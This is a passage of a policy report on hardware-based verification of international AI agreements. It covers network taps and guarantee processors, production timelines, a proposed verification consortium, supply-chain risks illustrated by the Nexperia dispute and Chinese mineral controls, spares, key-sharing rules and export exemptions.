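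Dividing the work went well for the superconducting wire, which six members made to a common specification. They produced about 100,000 kilometres, and world production of this type of wire rose from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100. Parallel taps resemble the wire more than the vessel, because each factory makes a complete product that an inspector can test on its own. A guarantee processor from one bloc inside an enclosure from another would be more like the vessel, so the blocs should test those parts together before either starts mass production.

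### How soon the devices could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment in developing and installing new systems.

The quickest way to build the taps is with an FPGA and other parts already on sale. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device this way in a few months. A custom chip would take about a year if nothing went wrong, assuming six months for design, four for manufacturing and packaging, and six weeks for testing. Taps for copper cables would take longer, because they expect at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

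Building a new factory takes much longer. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first plant there was still increasing production in July 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC says that developing a new leading-edge process and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years. A bloc that wants taps soon will have to use existing factories.

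The three blocs can work at the same time, so three versions need not take three times as long. But if every link needs all three taps, the agreement can't start until the slowest bloc finishes. If each bloc independently has a 70% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is 34%. The chance that at least two do is 78%, so the agreement could start sooner if it let links run with two taps until the third arrived. The bloc without a tap would have to accept weaker evidence until then.

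As of summer 2026, the engineering was still at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo described a pilot it was building with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot would repeat some of the AI work to check the prover's declarations. Amodo also described separate work on hashing packets, analysing power use and wiping memory. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

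These projects should show whether taps work on real AI hardware, but they don't test production in rival countries. Obtaining trusted chips may also take longer than designing the tap, since Cankaya expects that even one government would need years to obtain them.

### The proposed consortium

In August 2026, IFP proposed an AI Verification Consortium to speed up this work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead it with industry. The consortium would decide what the technology must be able to verify and by when, fund engineering teams, give them access to AI hardware and coordinate a pilot data centre that outsiders could verify. A year earlier, IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* had called for a dedicated, publicly backed research programme.

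IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is expensive for a small research group, so it wants AI companies to lend or donate equipment. It thinks charities could run the consortium without the government, but argues that government leadership may be necessary to make rival AI companies cooperate closely. Officials could also tell engineers what a future agreement would need to verify.

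One of its proposals is a contest that would be especially useful for testing hardware from several sources. Teams would each receive a small AI cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They could win prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. Both companies and national AI institutes could take part. If some teams had to use taps or auditing computers that their opponents had built, the contest would also test whether each side could contain hardware it didn't trust.

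An American-led consortium could produce a tap for the American bloc, but China would probably want a separate programme for its own bloc. The two programmes could still share a specification and test messages. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that dialogue would be a natural place to agree on the specification and test messages.

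The field may have too few people and too little money to develop three versions at once. IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification. Ten engineers for each of three versions would take more than half of them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for the whole area, including secure enclosures and attacks on existing devices. The three tap designs alone would cost $15 million in the example.

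## Keeping supply going when a country withdraws

A government that helps build a verification system can later cut off the parts it supplies. How quickly this does damage and how long the other governments have to respond both depend on the method.

An export ban works slowly if the taps are already installed. Suppose China stops shipping taps when all 1,000 Chinese ones in the example are running, and 1% of those still working fail each month. Even with no spares, about 886 would still work a year later. Refusing repairs would have much the same effect, since failed taps would not return to service.

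Withholding firmware updates, or the keys that sign them, can take effect much faster. Under Petrie and colleagues' update rule, every guarantee processor would block its AI chip within about three months if updates stopped. A tap with no such deadline would keep running, but nobody could fix a newly discovered security flaw in it.

A government can also seize the firm that makes the devices, or leave the agreement and take its inspectors and keys with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. A verification agreement could require a year, about as long as it can take to qualify a new supplier, but a government that wants to leave sooner might ignore the notice period.

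### The Nexperia dispute

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia is a recent example of governments breaking up a working supply chain. It makes simple chips for car parts such as brakes and electric windows, and they sell for fractions of a penny each. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, the silicon discs that hold many unfinished chips. But in mid-2025 about 80% of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China, mostly at a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, according to S&P Global (2025).

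On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government invoked its Goods Availability Act, which it had last used in 1952. The law let the economics minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the government accused Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded its owner, Wingtech, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. An Amsterdam court separately suspended him and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent control.

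China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nissan and Honda had to cut production, and the car-parts maker Bosch reduced working hours at its factories, according to a Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post. Bosch was buying €200 million of Nexperia products a year and did not have enough alternatives ready. Toyota was better prepared because it had told suppliers, ever since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, to keep several months' stock of chips.

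The Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on October 26. The Chinese unit also lost access to computer systems and data held abroad, as Ma Si reported in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The half of the company that could make wafers had lost most of its packaging, and the packaging plant had no wafers.

The governments backed down within weeks. China allowed some exports after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. But the two halves of the company remained divided. Some carmakers bought wafers from the European side and shipped them to China themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Carmakers take matters into their own hands to address Nexperia semiconductor shortage*. Just Auto's *Wafer workaround amid Nexperia dispute* notes that this might not work for smaller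 customers.

Each half has since replaced much of what it lost. The Chinese unit said in August 2026 that it had reached mass production with its own wafers in less than 11 months, Ma Si reported in the state newspaper China Daily. The Dutch side has expanded packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines and had about 55 billion units of annual capacity by October, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). Losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries contributed to $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half the year's revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

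The Dutch company is suing Wingtech for $2 billion, and Wingtech is asking a court in Dongguan to award it about $1.2 billion and restore its control. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

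When one country makes a chip and another packages it, either can stop production. In the tap example, three governments would have to act to stop production of every version of the main chip within months. If the European bloc made its chip in France but had it packaged in China, two would be enough, because China could stop both the European and the Chinese versions. Each bloc should therefore package its chips on its own territory or keep a second packaging plant ready elsewhere.

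The dispute also suggests that controlling a factory can matter more than controlling the company that owns it. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, told Reuters that the Dutch "only took over an office building".

### China's mineral controls

China could also interrupt production by withholding raw materials. It refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Some of its export controls are in force and others are suspended.

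China has required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and yttrium, since April 2025. The trade truce of November 2025 left that requirement in place, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. The truce did suspend the October 2025 rule on foreign products made with more than a 0.1% share of Chinese rare earths. That suspension now lasts until January 10, 2027.

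In December 2024, China separately banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended the ban until January 27, 2027, but exporters still need licences and still can't sell to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). This ban matters more for taps, because manufacturers use germanium in optical fibre and gallium in some lasers. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

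A few thousand taps need very little of any of these materials, so a stock of finished transceivers would probably be enough protection. Timing is a bigger concern, because in November 2026 China extended both suspensions by only two months, and qualifying a new supplier can take a year. Buyers who wait to see whether the controls return will be too late to qualify a new supplier in time.

### Spares and stored designs

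Spare units are the first preparation to make, because they work immediately. A simple formula gives the number needed:

spares = (monthly failures + monthly growth) × months to requalify a replacement

Growth is the number of extra units the system needs each month. If 1% of 3,000 taps fail each month, the system isn't growing, and requalifying a replacement takes 12 months, the blocs need 30 × 12 = 360 spares. At Cankaya's prices, the parts would cost about $2.1 million, less than 0.1% of the price of a $3 billion AI cluster. Growth can matter more than failures. If the system also grew by 60 taps a month, the blocs would need (30 + 60) × 12 = 1,080 spares.

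The 12 months is an assumption, but the Nexperia dispute supports it. One of Reuters' sources said that testing and approving alternatives for the German car-parts maker Hella could take up to a year.

The formula gives only the average number of failures. Each bloc has 1,000 taps of its own design and would need 120 of the 360 spares on average, but there is almost an even chance that it would need more within the year. With 138 spares, it would have about a 95% chance of having enough.

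The blocs should store the spares in several countries, because an export ban would trap any still in the maker's country. Devices stored for months are also easy targets for tampering, so both sides could seal the stores and occasionally test a few units.

Stored designs let another manufacturer continue production when the spares run out. A third party would hold the chip's logic, the firmware's source code, the test patterns and the exact versions of the design software. Nexperia's Chinese unit lost its data at about the same time as its wafers, so the files have to be somewhere the maker's government can't reach, and it would be safer to have two holders in different countries.

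The maker should store test data as carefully as the design. A new factory would have to redo the chip's layout anyway, and the test data would show whether the new version behaved like the old one.

### Licences that let another member take over

A factory with the right files might still have no legal right to use them. Nexperia's Dutch company owns the whole group's patents. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from relying in the EU on a Chinese judgment that would limit the Dutch company's ability to enforce its rights. A company that can make a chip in China might therefore not be allowed to sell it in Europe.

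The owner of each tap design could sign a licence in advance that lets another member take over production if deliveries stop for, say, 30 days. The licence would have to cover any circuits the designer licensed from other firms. It should also take effect without a court order, since Dutch and Chinese courts have issued conflicting orders about Nexperia. Wingtech sued Nexperia Netherlands under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firm Wingtech files lawsuit against Nexperia Netherlands over control dispute*). A government could use a similar law against a takeover licence, so the members would need to protect the licences in their own laws as well as in contracts.

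### Interchangeable interfaces, shared keys and drills

A replacement also has to work with the equipment around it. Manufacturers often solder Nexperia's chips directly onto larger components, and parts that look identical can perform differently in a car, so a substitute needs months of testing. Taps could avoid much of this if every version came in a separate box with the same optical connectors, power supply and message format. The blocs have to agree on these specifications when they design the taps.

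Common interfaces are most useful within a bloc, where a second trusted manufacturer could take over from the first. Between blocs, compatible connectors would not be enough for China to accept a European tap in place of its own.

Sharing the signing keys can prevent one government from disabling devices by withholding an update. This matters mainly for jointly designed guarantee processors, since each bloc can sign the firmware for its own taps. If all three blocs must sign every update, any of them can still stop the processors by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, two blocs could install a back door against the third's wishes.

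The agreement could require signatures from all three blocs for new code, but only two to renew permission to run code that all three had already approved. If China left, the processors would keep working, and the other two blocs could not secretly alter them. They also couldn't fix a new security flaw, so the agreement would need a separate procedure for urgent repairs, perhaps one that let Chinese engineers inspect the fix before two blocs signed it.

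Drills would show whether any of this works. Once a year, one bloc could pretend to withdraw while the others installed spares and renewed the firmware without that bloc's key. Another manufacturer could try to build ten taps from the stored files without help from the original designers. This test would be especially valuable because engineers often leave out details that seem obvious to them.

Companies may not follow through on plans to secure backup supplies. Carmakers promised to strengthen their supply lines after the chip shortages of 2020 and 2021, but four years later one European carmaker still had no alternative supplies for its Nexperia chips, because they were so cheap and plentiful.

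### When one bloc's tap is missing

The agreement also has to specify what an AI data centre may do while a tap is missing. Suppose a Chinese tap on an American link breaks and China doesn't replace it. Stopping the link would let China block American work by withholding the replacement, while letting it run would deprive China of evidence and give the United States a reason to make Chinese taps fail.

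No governments have negotiated a rule for this. The table compares some possibilities, using 30 days as an example.

| Rule for the American link | China's power to stop work | China's loss of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Immediate | None |
| Keep running indefinitely | None | Permanent |
| Run for 30 days, then stop | Delayed by 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Run for 30 days, then continue with a substitute tap | None, if a substitute is available | Up to 30 days, then weaker evidence |
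| Run for 30 days, then stop only if the American side caused the gap | None, if investigators can establish the cause | Permanent if China caused the gap |

A time limit alone only postpones the veto. The last rule is the fairest, because each side bears the consequences of its own refusal. If China won't ship a tap, the link continues and China loses evidence, but if the American operator damages the tap or turns away Chinese technicians, the link stops. The two sides would spend the 30 days examining the broken tap and the delivery records together. If they couldn't establish the cause, a sealed Chinese spare already at the site would be the best substitute.

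The fallback period has to be long enough to install a spare but shorter than the training run that a cheater might want to hide. Large runs can take months, so 30 days is reasonable, but a year would be far too long. Qualifying a new supplier takes longer than the period can safely last, so the blocs need spares even with a good fallback rule.

A cheater could also move the gaps from link to link, so the agreement should limit how many taps can be missing at once. If ten Chinese taps fail each month and each takes two weeks to replace, about five will be missing on an average day. Accidental failures would almost never reach a limit of 20.

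China would still have some protection during a gap, because the American and European taps would keep recording hashes and auditors could later check more jobs from the affected link. This would reassure China less if it thought the Europeans might help the Americans cheat.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, could organise some of these preparations among allies. It began in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October 2026, according to The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*. The founding Pax Silica Declaration encourages members to cooperate on semiconductors, minerals and trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables. Many of these are also used to make taps.

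Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused. He sees few tangible results so far but still considers it the group of countries best placed to advance American technological leadership.

On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task and to set up working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The five proposed groups include one on supply-chain cooperation and one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". Members have discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates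 in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, Anews reported.

The declaration could help members find weak points in their supply chains. Helberg said they would share information on where those chains need diversification, according to Business Today. But the declaration is not binding, and it provides no money, new factories or shares of production capacity, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out. It doesn't oblige any member to keep supplying the others in a crisis.

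China objected to the approach. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

Spreading production among allies would still help the United States keep its own taps running. If Japan and the United Kingdom could both make the American version, losing one factory would not stop supply. China wouldn't have to trust any of those factories, because it would rely on its own taps for evidence and its own gateways to prevent leaks. The benefit would be smaller for a European bloc that wanted independence from the United States, since American export rules could apply to many of the same factories.

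China might regard ten allied suppliers as a single supplier when it must also trust the device, as with a jointly designed guarantee processor. Joining the declaration could even make a country less useful as a neutral supplier. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might otherwise have been candidates, but China may now see them as part of an American group.

### The export exemptions an agreement would need

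The declaration also aims to keep sensitive technology away from hostile governments, but a verification agreement might require members to give Chinese inspectors sample chips, layouts and test data. The two could coexist only if the agreement included clear exemptions.

An exemption from American export controls would have to cover finished devices, spares, repairs, firmware and technical information. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export under American law, so even a joint design review might need permission.

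The exemption should also continue to apply if a supplier's legal status changes. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and a rule issued in September 2025 extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The Dutch government tried to get Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia exempted. The United States later agreed to delay the rule as part of the truce with China, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). A tap maker could face the same restrictions if a blacklisted company owned at least half of it.

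China would need to guarantee licences for the minerals and components in the devices. It would also have to relax its ban on sales to American military users, because the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency carries out arms control inspections and might well handle the taps. Every member would need to promise not to use emergency powers, such as those in the Dutch act, to redirect devices meant for another member.

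Quantity limits would make these exemptions harder to abuse. The example needs 3,000 taps to install, 1,050 to destroy in inspections and 360 spares, so an exemption for 4,410 units would be enough and leave little room for smuggling.

The exemptions should also continue for at least 12 months after a member announces that it is leaving, so that the others have time to qualify a replacement. A government could still break its promise and stop shipments, but the others would know who had caused the shortage and which fallback rule to apply.
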